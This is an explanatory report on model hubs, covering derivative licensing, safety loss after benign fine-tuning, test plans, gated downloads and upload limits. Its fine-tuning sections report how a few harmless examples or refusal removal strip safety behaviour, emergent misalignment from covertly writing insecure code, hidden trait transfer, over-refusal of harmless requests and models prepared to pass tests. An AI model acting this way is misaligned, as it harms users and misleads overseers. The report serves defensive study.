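None of these audits can measure intent, because a careless uploader and a dishonest one can leave the same label. Most of the indirect evidence suggests carelessness. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* checked 462 models and datasets from 15 prominent organisations, and only seven had both the licence text and a copyright notice. These organisations had little to gain from the omission. The study attributes much of the problem to the hub's design. Programmers on GitHub expect a separate licence file, but people on Hugging Face mostly fill in a metadata field and assume that is enough.

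Many users are also unsure what the terms mean. Wang and colleagues read 171 licence discussions on model pages and found that 21% were questions about what a licence allowed, compared with under 4% for software on GitHub. They also reported 60 conflicts to developers, who confirmed 11, denied nine and had not yet responded to the rest. The developers who had already fixed eight of the confirmed conflicts probably hadn't intended to deceive anyone.

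Laufer and colleagues offer a less innocent explanation, which is that pressure towards openness outweighs developers' fear of legal action. A developer might know Gemma's terms and expect nobody to enforce them. A hub could look for better evidence of intent in a repository's edit history. An uploader who restores the Apache label after a correction, or deletes the lineage tag while changing the licence, is more likely to have acted deliberately than one who never changed the default.

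### Whether model licences bind anyone

Lawyers disagree about how enforceable these licences are. Copyright binds everyone, while a contract generally binds only those who agreed to it. A developer's ability to enforce a licence against people who never agreed to it therefore depends largely on whether copyright covers the weights.

Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, argue that current US copyright law may well not protect model weights. Copyright protects human expression, but an algorithm sets the weights, and the people who run it influence them only indirectly. The weights are also functional, which further weakens the case for protection. Henderson and Lemley distinguish weights from compiled computer programs, which are also long strings of numbers but which copyright protects because they derive from code a person wrote.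 McCabe (2026), in *Shadow Derivatives*, agrees that weights are functional and fall outside the copyright rules on derivative works, but argues that exclusive control over what models learn has emerged by other means.

The case for copyright in model weights rests on the developer's choices of data, algorithms and settings. *Training Foundation Models as Data Compression* (2024) leaves open whether those choices are enough to make someone the author of the weights. It also discusses the idea that weights are a compressed version of the training data. If they are, copyright might cover them, but the rights would belong at least partly to the data's creators, which would hardly help Google enforce Gemma's terms.

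Courts have enforced open-source licence conditions. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* cites the US case *Jacobsen v. Katzer* and a 2024 French judgment that awarded substantial damages for breaches of the GPL. But both cases concerned human-written code.

In March 2025, the Beijing Intellectual Property Court upheld a judgment for Douyin, TikTok's Chinese sister app, against a company that had copied its photo-effects model. The court relied on unfair competition law and rejected copyright protection, according to National Law Review's *Artificial Intelligence Models Can Be Protected with the Anti-Unfair Competition Law* (2025). The European Commission's IP Helpdesk (2025) explains that the defendant had directly used the model's structure and parameters to develop similar effects. The ruling helps a developer against a competitor who copies a model, but probably not against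 a hobbyist who leaves out a licence notice.

In the Gemma example, Google could have a contract claim against the hobbyist, who accepted its terms to download the model. If there is no copyright in the weights, Google would have a much weaker claim against the company, which got the merge from someone else and never saw those terms. The notice requirements of MIT and Apache 2.0 would be just as hard to enforce for weights. The audits count departures from written terms, and a court might therefore not treat all of them as infringements.

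A company would still be unwise to ignore the terms, because the law is unsettled and differs between countries. A hub shouldn't rely on licences to prevent misuse. Henderson and Lemley recommend using legislation, rather than private terms, to distinguish good uses of AI from bad ones and restrict the bad ones.

### Automatic inheritance and warnings at upload

Correct labels are useful even if the terms prove unenforceable, because a company can't weigh a legal risk it doesn't know about. The simplest improvement would be for the hub to fill in the parent's licence whenever an uploader names a parent. In 85% of the pairs that Laufer and colleagues studied, this would match the label the uploader chose. The uploader should be able to change it, since someone who fine-tunes an Apache 2.0 model may want stricter terms. If a merge combines one parent under CC BY-SA with another under CC BY-NC,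 no licence satisfies both, and the hub should point out the conflict instead of choosing a licence.

The hub shouldn't guess a licence when it doesn't know the parent, because a wrong guess might look like permission from the owner. The metadata-predicting program in *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* was much less accurate for licences, at 78.6%.

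Warnings at upload could work well if the hub limited them to clear cases. Three patterns made up 78% of the conflicts that the same study found in declared licences: dropping a non-commercial condition, replacing a custom AI licence with an ordinary one, and changing a share-alike licence. If the hub also warned about every mix of MIT and Apache 2.0, uploaders would soon ignore the warnings. The burden would be small, because only about 30% of the 2,500 new models a day name a parent and 15% of those change the licence, so at most about 110 uploaders a day would see a warning.

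A warning could usually suggest a compatible licence too. Jewitt and colleagues' 2025 prototype found at least one for 78% of dataset–model conflicts and 86% of model–application conflicts. The hub could also add the full licence text to the repository and copy over the parent's notices, which would fix the most common omission without any work from the uploader.

The main weakness is that uploaders can avoid the warning by leaving the parent blank. A strict system might encourage this, and the hub would then lose the lineage tag as well as the correct licence. It would be better to let people publish after a warning and show the licences of all known ancestors beside the uploader's own label. The company in the Gemma example would then have seen Google's terms on the merge's page, provided both uploaders had named their parents.

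## Testing whether safety behaviour survives fine-tuning

Once a company knows which licence applies to a model, it still needs to know how the model behaves. A fine-tuned model may help with requests that its parent refused, even if the uploader trained it only on harmless data.

### How harmless data weakens refusals

Near the end of training, developers usually teach a language model to refuse harmful requests by showing it examples of them with suitable replies. Suppose the Lisbon lawyer fine-tunes such a model on 20,000 legal questions, all with helpful answers and no refusals. Training changes the weights to make those answers more likely, and nothing penalises a change that also makes refusals less likely. The lawyer then tests the model on legal questions, sees that accuracy has gone up, and uploads it.

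In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of everyday instructions and answers. Both models then gave more harmful responses on average. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) recount this work in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* and add that most well-intentioned developers probably don't know they are deploying a less safe model.

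How much safety behaviour a model loses in fine-tuning varies widely. *SafeTune* (Seth, Sadhu and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned four small models on up to five kinds of harmless data and averaged their refusal rates over seven benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions. Of the 16 resulting models, 15 refused harmful requests less often than their parent models. Training on mathematics lowered the refusal rate by at most 5.6 percentage points, while training on the Dolly dataset lowered it by 26 to 44. Training on code lowered it by 0.3 points for Qwen3-4B and 64.5 for Llama 3.2 3B, so a hub can't predict the loss from the subject of the data.

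Tests of a model's usefulness can easily miss a loss of safety behaviour. When Seth and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on 8,000 conversations between patients and doctors, its score on medical exam questions held steady, but its refusal rate on one benchmark fell from 87.0% to 57.5%. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports the same pattern in models that take speech as input. After harmless fine-tuning, one model's rate of compliance with harmful requests rose by 53 percentage points, while its accuracy on reasoning questions fell by only five points.

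Safety behaviour can survive fine-tuning. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compared 14 medical models with general-purpose counterparts and found no significant average difference in safety. Seven of the medical models did better than their counterparts.

### Why it happens

*Unforgotten Safety* (2025) treats the loss of refusals as catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses an old skill while learning a new one. An experiment by Fraser and colleagues gives this explanation some support. They had Llama 3.2 1B answer the questions in Alpaca and Dolly, then fine-tuned it on its own answers. Harmful responses increased far less than after training on the datasets' original answers, so the damage seems to come mainly from new content rather than from fine-tuning itself.

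Safety training may mostly affect the first few words of a reply. *SafeCOMM* (2025) compared three telecommunications fine-tunes with versions of the model that had never had safety training. The fine-tunes' predictions differed clearly from those of the untrained versions at the start of a reply to a harmful request, but soon became similar. A fine-tune like these may begin with "I cannot, but" and then comply.

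Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, argue that a fine-tuned model still recognises harmful requests, but that this recognition no longer determines its response. They tracked signals for refusing and complying through the layers of a model before and after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples. After fine-tuning, the refusal signal still grew from layer to layer, but the compliance signal grew more. Copying the last layer's activity from the original model into the fine-tuned one restored 96.9% of the preference for refusing. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the last layer's activity almost directly determines the next word. It is more convincing that ten safety examples brought harmful answers back to zero, which would be surprising if the model had to learn from scratch what to refuse.

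The loss of safety may also be sudden. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tracked Qwen3-8B's weights during fine-tuning on 5,000 Dolly examples. The weights drifted steadily in a direction associated with unsafe behaviour. The model's safety score fell only from about 5 to 4 at first, but then dropped below 1 even though the drift had slowed. An uploader who checks safety halfway through training could therefore get a reassuring result and publish a much less safe model.

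These explanations are largely compatible, but none of them lets a hub calculate how much safety a particular fine-tune has lost. The training method also matters, as these results from Guo and colleagues for Llama 3.1 8B show:

| Harmless fine-tuning | Harmful requests answered | General knowledge score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2% | 68.6 |
| All weights, 100 examples | 75.4% | 55.0 |
| LoRA adapter, 100 examples | 2.4% | 68.2 |
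| All weights, 5,000 examples | 71.2% | 28.0 |
| LoRA adapter, 5,000 examples | 44.8% | 65.3 |

Guo and colleagues emphasise that 100 examples can be enough, but the model trained that way also lost nearly 14 points on general knowledge, which a careful uploader would notice. The adapter trained on 5,000 examples is more worrying for a hub. It lost only about three points but answered seven times as many harmful requests as the original model, and it is much closer to what a hobbyist would normally make.

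### An audit of published fine-tunes

Researchers made most of these models for their own experiments. Han and Takahashi instead audited models that other people had published on Hugging Face. They narrowed about 2,700 tagged derivatives to 14 models with one to two billion parameters. Two were the reference models, Llama 3.2 1B Instruct and Qwen3 1.7B, which left eight models to compare with Llama and four to compare with Qwen.

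The audit used 15 public benchmarks with 12,538 prompts, setting aside about 40% of the prompts for scoring. Five benchmarks measured safety in general and five measured whether a model would assist with cyberattacks. Three more tested whether it accepted harmless requests that sound alarming, and two tested general ability. Three language models judged each answer, and the majority decided. Higher scores are better on all four axes, so a minus sign in this table means that the derivative did worse than the reference model:

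| Model | Safety | Cyber | Accepting harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Compared with Llama 3.2 1B Instruct** | | | |
| Llama 3.2 1B before instruction training | −17.5 | −34.5 | +3.5 |
| Aegis-SFT-DPO, for conversation | −14.2 | −29.9 | −0.8 |
| Instruct-v2-FC, for calling software functions | −5.7 | +4.3 | −1.7 |
| code-instruct, for programming | −3.1 | −2.1 | +12.6 |
| CyberXP_Agent, for assessing cyber threats | −2.0 | +16.2 | +10.3 |
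| A model with its refusals deliberately removed | −1.9 | +0.7 | −2.0 |
| APIGen-FC, for calling software functions | −1.1 | −4.9 | −0.9 |
| Vikhr-Instruct, for step-by-step answers | +6.2 | +11.6 | −0.5 |
| **Compared with Qwen3 1.7B** | | | |
| Sushi-Coder, for programming | −13.5 | −15.8 | −9.0 |
| A model deliberately trained on harmful data | −2.7 | +2.9 | −18.6 |
| DynaGuard, for checking other models' output | +0.5 | −4.3 | −23.0 |
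| Qwen3-1.7B-FC, for calling software functions | +18.5 | +8.2 | −29.7 |

The eight models in the Llama group lost an average of 4.9 points of safety, or 39.13 points in total. The largest loss belongs to Meta's own base model, which hasn't been trained to follow instructions. That model isn't a derivative of the Instruct version, and it can't have lost safety training it never received. Without it, the total loss is 21.66 points and the average over the remaining seven models is 3.1. The average loss on the cyber axis falls from 4.8 points to 0.6.

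The true accidental loss may be even smaller. Han and Takahashi also measured how much one layer's weights differed from those of the Instruct model. The difference was 18.3% for the base model, Aegis-SFT-DPO and code-instruct, but no more than 3.8% for the other five. Aegis-SFT-DPO and code-instruct were therefore probably made from the base model, not the Instruct model. If so, the five models that were made from the Instruct model lost only 0.9 points on average, and one of those had its refusals removed on purpose. In that case, fine-tuning didn't make Aegis-SFT-DPO unsafe, though people who use it still get an unsafe model.

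The Qwen group's safety score rose by an average of 0.7 points. This average includes a loss of 13.5 points for Sushi-Coder and a gain of 18.5 for Qwen3-1.7B-FC, which also became much more likely to refuse harmless requests. All four Qwen derivatives became worse in that respect, by an average of 20.1 points. A hub that tested only harmful requests would have measured Qwen3-1.7B-FC's large safety gain but missed the increase in refusals of harmless requests.

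The audit shows that individual models can lose a lot of safety, but not how common this is, because the 12 models don't represent the hub as a whole. Han and Takahashi chose from the best-documented derivatives, and only 65 of the nearly 1,300 model cards they screened described the task, method, data and safety measures. They also deliberately included unsafe models. One of these had its refusals removed but still scored within two points of its parent on safety, which casts doubt on how well the test detects lost refusals. One possible reason for the small difference is that the researchers gave every model the same written instruction to refuse unsafe requests, which users wouldn't necessarily do.

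### A safety patch for a whole family

Han and Takahashi also built a patch that can restore some of the lost safety without retraining. Their program compares how the original model responds internally to harmful and harmless prompts, and stores the difference as a very small adapter. Anyone running a fine-tune of that model can load the adapter on top. Extracting it takes a minute or two for a small model, and the same adapter then works for the whole family. These were the average changes in score with the main version of the patch:

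| Group | Safety | Cyber | Accepting harmless requests | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, eight models | +8.5 | +2.9 | −2.1 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3 1.7B, four models | +3.5 | +9.0 | −1.9 | +0.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, four models | +1.3 | +3.9 | −4.4 | +1.6 |
| Qwen3.5 27B, four models | +5.6 | +3.1 | −7.6 | −2.5 |

In the small Llama group, the gain in safety was larger than the average loss. Models also refused more harmless requests, especially the larger models. Although the group improved on average, three of the eight small Llama models, including Vikhr-Instruct, scored lower overall with the patch than without it. An older method, RESTA, gave the same overall improvement in this group, with a smaller gain in safety (5.9 points) but slightly fewer refusals of harmless requests.

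The gains may be smaller in practice, because the prompts used to build the patch and to score it came from the same benchmarks. The patch also works only within one model family, so a user has to know the fine-tune's parent. A hub could offer it as an optional download for models that do badly in a safety test, but the hub would need to retest each patched model. Han and Takahashi plan to release the patches in stages after a misuse review, since the same material could help someone weaken a model.

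### Why tests of the same model disagree

The audit's three judges were unanimous on only 22.4% of answers. Relying on a single judge could turn the patch's average gain in safety into a loss. Other research shows that the choice of judge is one of several that can change a result.

Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned the same models five times with different random seeds, which determine such things as the order of the training examples. They then tested each version on 440 harmful requests. After four passes through the Dolly dataset, one version of Llama 3.2 1B complied with 73% of the requests and another with 82%, although the data and settings were the same. Repeating the test on a single version also gave different results, because the model's output was partly random.

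Variation between random seeds is a bigger problem for researchers than for a hub. Researchers want to know what a training method usually does, so they need to test more than one model, while a hub only needs to know about the file someone uploaded. But the hub shouldn't assume that a fine-tune is safe because another one made with the same recipe passed.

The choice of benchmark can reverse the conclusion. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on school mathematics. The resulting model was safer than the original on one benchmark and less safe on another. In the *SafeTune* experiments, a medical fine-tune of Llama 3.1 8B refused 79.5% of the harmful requests in one benchmark but 22.1% in another.

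Results also depend on whether the tester counts refusals or harmful answers. A model asked to write an insult might write one too mild to harm anybody, which counts as a failure to refuse but not as a harmful answer. Vishnubhotla and colleagues measured both for fine-tunes of Llama 3.2 1B and often found that harmful answers fell while compliance rose as training went on. This may partly explain why Fraser's team, which counted compliance, found that every fine-tune became less safe, while the later study found that some became safer. Several researchers worked on both studies, so the different conclusions probably come more from the methods than from the people.

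Fine-tuning can also damage a model in ways that make it look unsafe. Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on multiple-choice science questions, after which it often answered harmful requests with a single letter. The program judging its answers labelled many of these letters unsafe, and the apparent rate of harmful answers rose from 27.0% to 48.7%. A hub should therefore check that a model still writes coherent sentences before interpreting its safety score.

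### How innocent uploaders can spread other faults

Fine-tuning can also introduce bad behaviour that has little to do with refusals. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models to write insecure code without warning the user. The models then gave harmful or hostile answers to questions unrelated to programming, which the researchers called emergent misalignment. When they changed the training examples so that the user asked for insecure code for a security class, the effect disappeared. The models seem to have learned something about the kind of assistant that would secretly write bad code.

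Someone could cause this by accident, for example by training a coding assistant on old programs full of security holes. Betley's training data consisted of insecure code, but an ordinary collection would also include sound code, so the effect might be weaker or absent. However, Fraser and colleagues cite a separate study in which a small percentage of harmful examples was enough to reduce safety, which at least suggests that an uploader can't rely on good examples to outweigh bad ones.

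Subliminal learning is harder to guard against. In a 2025 demonstration, Alex Cloud and colleagues gave one model a trait, such as a preference for owls, and had it generate long lists of numbers. They removed anything that referred to the trait, then trained a second model on the numbers. The second model developed the same preference. Harmful tendencies could pass between models in the same way. The effect appeared when both models came from the same base model, but generally not when they came from different ones.

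Hubs suit this kind of transfer well, since people often train on answers written by other models and a few base models account for a large share of derivatives. Suppose someone uses a faulty Qwen fine-tune to write 50,000 practice questions and publishes them as a dataset, and a second person trains another Qwen model on them. The second model could pick up the fault even if both people read the questions carefully and found nothing wrong. A content filter probably wouldn't help either. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) notes that checking a dataset for openly harmful content doesn't measure how training on it changes a model's behaviour. The best precaution is to record which model wrote the data, so that users can trace the fault if someone discovers it later. Nobody seems to know how often either kind of fault spreads on public hubs.

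### A test plan a hub could afford

A hub can't remove all this uncertainty, but it could find large losses of safety with little effort. For each language model, it would first confirm the parent, comparing weights if necessary, and test the parent once with the same questions and settings it uses for the derivative. The Aegis-SFT-DPO case shows why this matters. The hub should use the chat format that the uploader recommends and add no safety instructions of its own, because that is how most people will run the model.

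The test could have 1,800 questions, about as many as Vishnubhotla and colleagues used:

- 1,000 harmful requests, with 250 from each of four benchmarks;
- 300 harmless requests that sound alarming, to detect excessive refusals;
- 400 ordinary questions, to check that the model still gives sensible answers;
- 100 open questions about such things as the model's goals and advice for everyday problems, to look for emergent misalignment.

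The model would answer each question twice. One judging program would count refusals and another would count harmful answers, and the hub would publish both results. The hub should regularly replace some of the questions and keep some secret, or uploaders could train their models to pass the test.

The cost estimate below is for a model with 8 billion parameters. It assumes 300-token answers, one H100 chip at $2 an hour and a speed of 2,000 tokens a second, which is modest for a chip that handles many questions at once.

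| Step | Chip time | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Load the model | 5 minutes | $0.17 |
| Answer 1,800 questions twice | 9 minutes | $0.30 |
| Judge the answers with two programs | 10 minutes | $0.33 |
| Total | 24 minutes | $0.80 |

Human review is more expensive. If a reviewer earning $50 an hour spends 20 minutes reading the answers of each model that does badly, that adds about $17 per reviewed model. If one model in ten needs a review, the average cost is around $2.50 per model. Testing the 44,000 models that get nearly all downloads would cost about $110,000. Having a person review each one for a full working day would cost $17.6 million. Large models would cost more to test, but many of the most popular models are small and don't generate text, so they wouldn't need this test.

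Running the automated part on all 2,500 or so daily uploads would cost at most about $730,000 a year if they were all this size. It would be more sensible to test a new model only after it reaches a certain number of downloads or derivatives.

The hub also needs a threshold high enough that it doesn't wrongly accuse thousands of uploaders by chance. If a parent refuses 90% of 250 requests, random variation alone will rarely produce a difference of more than about six percentage points. The hub could flag only models that score at least ten points below their parent on two of the four benchmarks. This rule would miss small losses, including the average loss in the Llama group, but would catch most of the large ones in the *SafeTune* experiments.

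If a model is flagged, the hub could show the result on the model's page and suggest a repair to the uploader, but it shouldn't remove the model automatically. In experiments by Guo and colleagues, 50 safety examples were enough to restore refusals even after fine-tuning on 5,000 harmless examples. The hub should link its test result to the exact files it tested, since Chae and colleagues rightly propose that safety claims apply only to one specific release. If the uploader changes the weights, the hub should run the test again.

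### What a pass would not show

A model can do well on general safety tests and still behave unsafely in the job people use it for. Seth and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 1,035 loan decisions. Its refusal rate on general benchmarks fell only from 91.5% to 87.5%. But when they tried to make it discriminate between loan applicants, it never refused, and 95.8% of its answers used characteristics such as sex or religion as reasons. The original model had refused only 8.3% of these requests, so looking only at the change would have made the problem seem minor. For models that advise on loans or medicine, a hub should publish the fine-tuned model's scores as well as the change from the original.

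Test questions are also tidier than real ones. *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (Shen, Wu and Yu, 2026) tested seven models on 240 clinical cases. All seven did well when the cases were clearly written, but their results diverged sharply when the cases read more like real patients' accounts. In *JMedEthicBench*, the score of the medical fine-tune of Qwen3-8B had dropped below 4.0 by the third turn of a conversation, so a test with single questions would have missed part of the problem. Most of these benchmarks are also in English, so a good result is weak evidence of how the Portuguese legal model responds in Portuguese.

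Passing a safety test would not rule out a hidden trait that none of the questions reveals, or an attack on the parent model that also works on the fine-tune. Someone acting in bad faith could also prepare a model specifically for the test.

The clinic's medical fine-tune might well pass every test in the plan. A question about chest pain is harmless, so the model is right to answer it, and a judging program could easily accept a confident diagnosis as helpful. To catch the mistake, the hub would need medical questions, with doctors agreeing in advance which ones the model must answer by telling the user to call an ambulance.

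## Controlling access with gated downloads and upload limits

Since tests miss some faults, a hub may also want to limit who can download a model and how quickly people can upload new ones. Hugging Face has both kinds of limit. Download limits mainly defend against misuse, while upload limits mainly reduce the number of models.

### How a gate works

The files of a gated model are available only to users who have accepted its conditions or received approval. Suppose the Lisbon lawyer wants to keep the Portuguese law model away from people who run public advice lines. Hugging Face's *Gated models* describes the process:

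1. The lawyer turns on access requests in the model's settings. This is the lawyer's choice, not the hub's.
2. The lawyer chooses how to approve requests. With automatic approval, the default, anyone who agrees to the conditions gets the files immediately. With manual approval, each person waits until the lawyer, or a script the lawyer has written, accepts or rejects them.
3. A user logs in and agrees to share their username and email address with the lawyer. The lawyer can also ask for other details, such as a company, country or purpose, and add a box to tick.
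4. The hub logs the user's name, email address and status, along with the times of the request and the decision. The lawyer can download this list.
5. The lawyer can withdraw access at any time without notice. A rejected user can't apply again, but the lawyer can instead reset a request, which lets the user start over.

Withdrawing access to a gated model only blocks future downloads. If a lawyer who published a legal model finds out that someone has put it on an advice line, withdrawing that person's access leaves them with a working copy but stops them from downloading any corrected version. The public could then get worse legal advice than if the lawyer had left access in place.

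Hugging Face approves individuals, not organisations, so a research group of 20 people may need 20 approvals. Organisations on a paid plan can let one request cover a whole collection of models. An uploader can also block users in the European Union, but the hub identifies them by IP address, so the block would not stop an EU resident who is travelling in Brazil.

Hugging Face generally stays out of individual access decisions. In the forum thread *Unable to access Llama 3.3 despite attaining it through Llama.com*, a user had got the model from Meta's site but couldn't get it on Hugging Face. Another user replied that Meta's employees make these decisions and that Hugging Face doesn't intervene in principle.

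### A gated model with fifty open derivatives

Suppose a company releases an 8-billion-parameter model and manually reviews each request to download it. It receives 10,000 requests and accepts 9,000. Other people publish 50 derivatives that anyone can download without approval: 30 quantized copies, 10 fine-tunes, 6 merges and 4 adapters.

The adapters don't weaken the gate, because they are useless without the base model. The other 46 derivatives each contain full weights, so any of the 1,000 people the company rejected can download one in minutes, and a good quantized copy behaves much like the original. If these 46 derivatives have 41,000 downloads in total, the company has contact details for at most 18% of the 50,000 downloads in the family.

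Asking the other uploaders to add gates wouldn't help much. If each had a 90% chance of agreeing, the chance that all 46 would agree would be less than 1%. Even at 99% each, there would be a 37% chance that at least one copy stayed open. These uploaders may not be breaking any rules, since they can pass on the terms of a licence such as Llama 3.1's without adding a gate.

Nobody seems to have counted how many gated models have open copies, but such copies are easy to find. In *Gated Repo Permission Still Pending*, a user was waiting for access to several Llama models, and the first reply suggested Unsloth's ungated versions. One complete open copy is enough to get around a gate, and the hub has around 58,000 models based on Meta's, judging by the summer figures.

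Gated models account for a small share of downloads. In the sample of popular models that *Economies of Open Intelligence* examined in detail, 2.4% of downloads in 2025 were of models that required users to accept conditions, and another 1.2% were of models that also required them to share information. Among models less than a year old, a 4-bit conversion of Llama 3.2 1B was in the top ten for downloads, but Meta's gated original was not. Some users probably chose the conversion because the file was smaller, so its ranking doesn't show how many people were avoiding Meta's form.

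### Extending the gate to derivatives

*It's Time to Act on the Risk of Efficient Personalized Text Generation* (2025), a position paper about models that imitate a particular person's writing, proposes that hubs extend a model's gate to its derivatives. Since uploaders could avoid this by not naming the parent model, the paper suggests automated checks of model similarity. The weight tests described earlier could perform these checks for most fine-tunes and quantized copies.

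If all 46 uploaders in the example had their own gates, however, users would have to give their email addresses to dozens of strangers. Having the hub check whether a user already has the company's approval would be better, but it would still give the company power over other people's work, including the power to refuse a competitor access to every derivative. A hub should therefore extend a gate only if the parent's licence requires it. The hub also couldn't control copies on other sites.

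### What a gate still achieves

A gate ensures that people see the terms before they download the model, and their acceptance may strengthen a later legal claim. It also gives the uploader a contact list. If the uploader discovers that the model cites a repealed law, they can email everyone who downloaded it from the original page. Without a gate, they can only post a notice and hope that users return to read it.

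The log may also help establish who had a model and when. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023) suggests that identifying users could help shift liability to them. However, a username and an email address are weak proof of identity, and the log doesn't show what people did with the files. The same paper discusses the controversy over GPT-4chan, a model trained on posts from the forum 4chan. Hugging Face staff said they couldn't find a licence or gate that would restrict it to research.

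*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) describes gates on downloadable models as technically unreliable, because approved users can pass the weights on, but still a barrier to sharing. Gates probably work best against casual users, who may not bother to look for another copy. Fraudsters have more reason to look for one and to lie on the access form.

Gates can be a bigger problem for people who follow the rules. In August 2026, hallowheart asked Meta to reconsider its refusal to grant access to SAM 3, a model that identifies objects in images (*Request for reconsideration of gated model access*). The applicant wanted it for non-commercial robotics research at the Harbin Institute of Technology in China. The United States restricts exports to that institute, which may explain the refusal, but the applicant didn't know the reason. Meta also refused access to landrock0720, an independent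 researcher who wanted to label images of industrial materials (*Request for Manual Review / Reset of Rejected SAM 3 Access*).

Two complaints don't show how often this happens, and Meta may have had good reasons. But a researcher without an institution has little to put on the form, and one in an excluded country can't improve their chances by explaining the project better. Refusing them does little to prevent misuse if an open copy exists. Manual approval makes the most sense for a model that hasn't spread yet, such as an early research version that the developer wants a few people to test.

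### What limits uploads

In December 2024, julien-c (2024) of Hugging Face wrote that public storage was free and, except in cases of blatant abuse, unlimited. A year later, the company was enforcing limits. This table combines figures from Hugging Face's *Storage limits*, Hugging Face's *Team & Enterprise plans* and Hugging Face's *Hub Rate limits*:

| Plan | Public storage | Hub requests per 5 minutes | File requests per 5 minutes |
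|---|---|---|---|
| Free | "Best-effort", with no fixed amount | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| PRO | Up to 10 TB | 2,500 | 12,000 |
| Team | 12 TB, plus 1 TB per member | 3,000 | 20,000 |
| Enterprise | 200 TB, plus 1 TB per member | 6,000 | 50,000 |
| Enterprise Plus | 500 TB, plus 1 TB per member | 10,000 | 100,000 |

The request limits were still in force in August 2026. "Hub requests" include searching and creating repositories, while "file requests" are mostly downloads. The PRO plan for individuals costs $9 a month. Since February 2026, paying users have been able to buy more public storage for $12 per terabyte a month, or $10 per terabyte if they buy 50 terabytes. No file can exceed 500 gigabytes.

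These quotas limit the size of uploads much more than their number. Ten terabytes can hold 625 full copies of an 8-billion-parameter model, 2,000 quantized copies at 5 gigabytes each, or 125,000 adapters at 80 megabytes each. So someone could flood the hub with undocumented adapters and stay well within the quota, while a careful volunteer who converts large models would soon run out of space.

Volunteers have already run into this problem. In December 2025, YarvixPA (2025) announced that QuantStack, a small team that converted image and video models, had reached its limit and would stop uploading. The team needed a plan that cost $20 per member a month, with a minimum of five members, and its founder couldn't afford it. ArtusDev, in *[QUANTING UPDATE]*, announced a pause in similar work and a plan to delete obsolete conversions to make room. ArtusDev's group had about 50 terabytes on the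 hub, mostly thanks to an earlier storage grant. At the current price, that much extra storage would cost $500 a month. Another user worried that old models would become hard or impossible to find.

A storage quota encourages people to clean up, but they may delete the wrong models. ArtusDev noted that few people make conversions in EXL3, one of the formats the group uses, so a deleted file may have no substitute. A hub that wants to reduce clutter would do better to start by removing exact duplicates and broken files.

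Hugging Face also limits how many repositories an account can create, but it doesn't publish the numbers because they change often. It already has limits for new accounts. In *Competitions Issue*, a user running contests on the hub couldn't create another repository for about 21 hours. According to the error message, new users' limits rise over time.

Account checks can also interrupt legitimate work. In the discussion *403 Forbidden*, abhranil14, a master's student with a paper deadline, had been unable to upload models for two weeks. An automated system had flagged the account's storage patterns, and the student was told to contact the company for verification. A later reply advised people with this problem to buy a paid plan. Payment may show that someone is serious about using the hub, but not that their models are useful or safe.

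Automated scans are less of a burden. According to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*, the hub scans every file each time someone changes a repository. Since October 2025, it has also shown results from the malware-checking service VirusTotal (2025) before people download a file. Another partner, Protect AI, reported scanning 4 million models in *4M Models Scanned*, though that total presumably includes several versions of the same model. These scans look for malicious code, so they can't detect whether a model lists the wrong parent model or gives dangerous medical advice.

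### How Ai2 got higher limits

In August 2026, the non-profit laboratory Ai2 (2026) announced that Hugging Face was roughly tripling the lab's storage to nearly 2,000 terabytes, almost ten times the base allowance of an Enterprise plan. Hugging Face also exempted Ai2's traffic from its standard rate limits. At $10 per terabyte, the storage would cost nearly $20,000 a month, although large customers can negotiate and Ai2 doesn't say what it pays.

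There is a good case for this exception because Ai2 publishes the training data, intermediate versions and test results that outside auditors need. An equal quota for everyone would make publishing them harder.

QuantStack could have applied for a grant, but Hugging Face asks applicants for evidence of impact, such as likes, downloads or citations. A new group can't easily get these without the storage space to publish. Hugging Face could also consider whether applicants name every parent model and test their conversions, which a small team can do from the start.

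### Three ways to slow uploads

A hub could slow uploads further by charging for each one, limiting new accounts or delaying a model's appearance in search results. The table compares an invented version of each:

| Measure | The Lisbon lawyer | A new volunteer team that converts 200 models a month | Someone who re-uploads a banned model | A large laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 per upload | Pays $1 | Pays $200 a month | Pays $1 | Hardly notices |
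| Five models in an account's first month | Is unaffected | Publishes 5 of 200 models in the first month | Needs only one upload | Has an old account or gets an exception |
| No search listing until the model passes basic checks | Waits a few hours | Waits a few hours per model | Sends buyers a direct link | Sends followers a direct link |

A $1 fee per upload would raise about $900,000 a year if uploads stayed at 2,500 a day, more than enough to pay for the automated safety test proposed earlier. But uploads would probably fall, and some people would move to other sites or put several models in one repository, which would make it harder to record which model each one came from. Even a small fee would exclude hobbyists who have no suitable bank card. Users would also lose some of the conversions that volunteers make.

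Limits on new accounts are better suited to sudden floods of uploads, including those from AI agents, although a determined person could open more accounts. They also restrict honest people with a lot to publish. PyPI, the main public library of Python software, has a similar limit. In *Request*, from July 2026, the PyPI user pace had reached the limit after creating four projects and asked for an exception to publish 19 more parts of the same system. A company with a contact at the hub can probably get such an exception faster than a newcomer.

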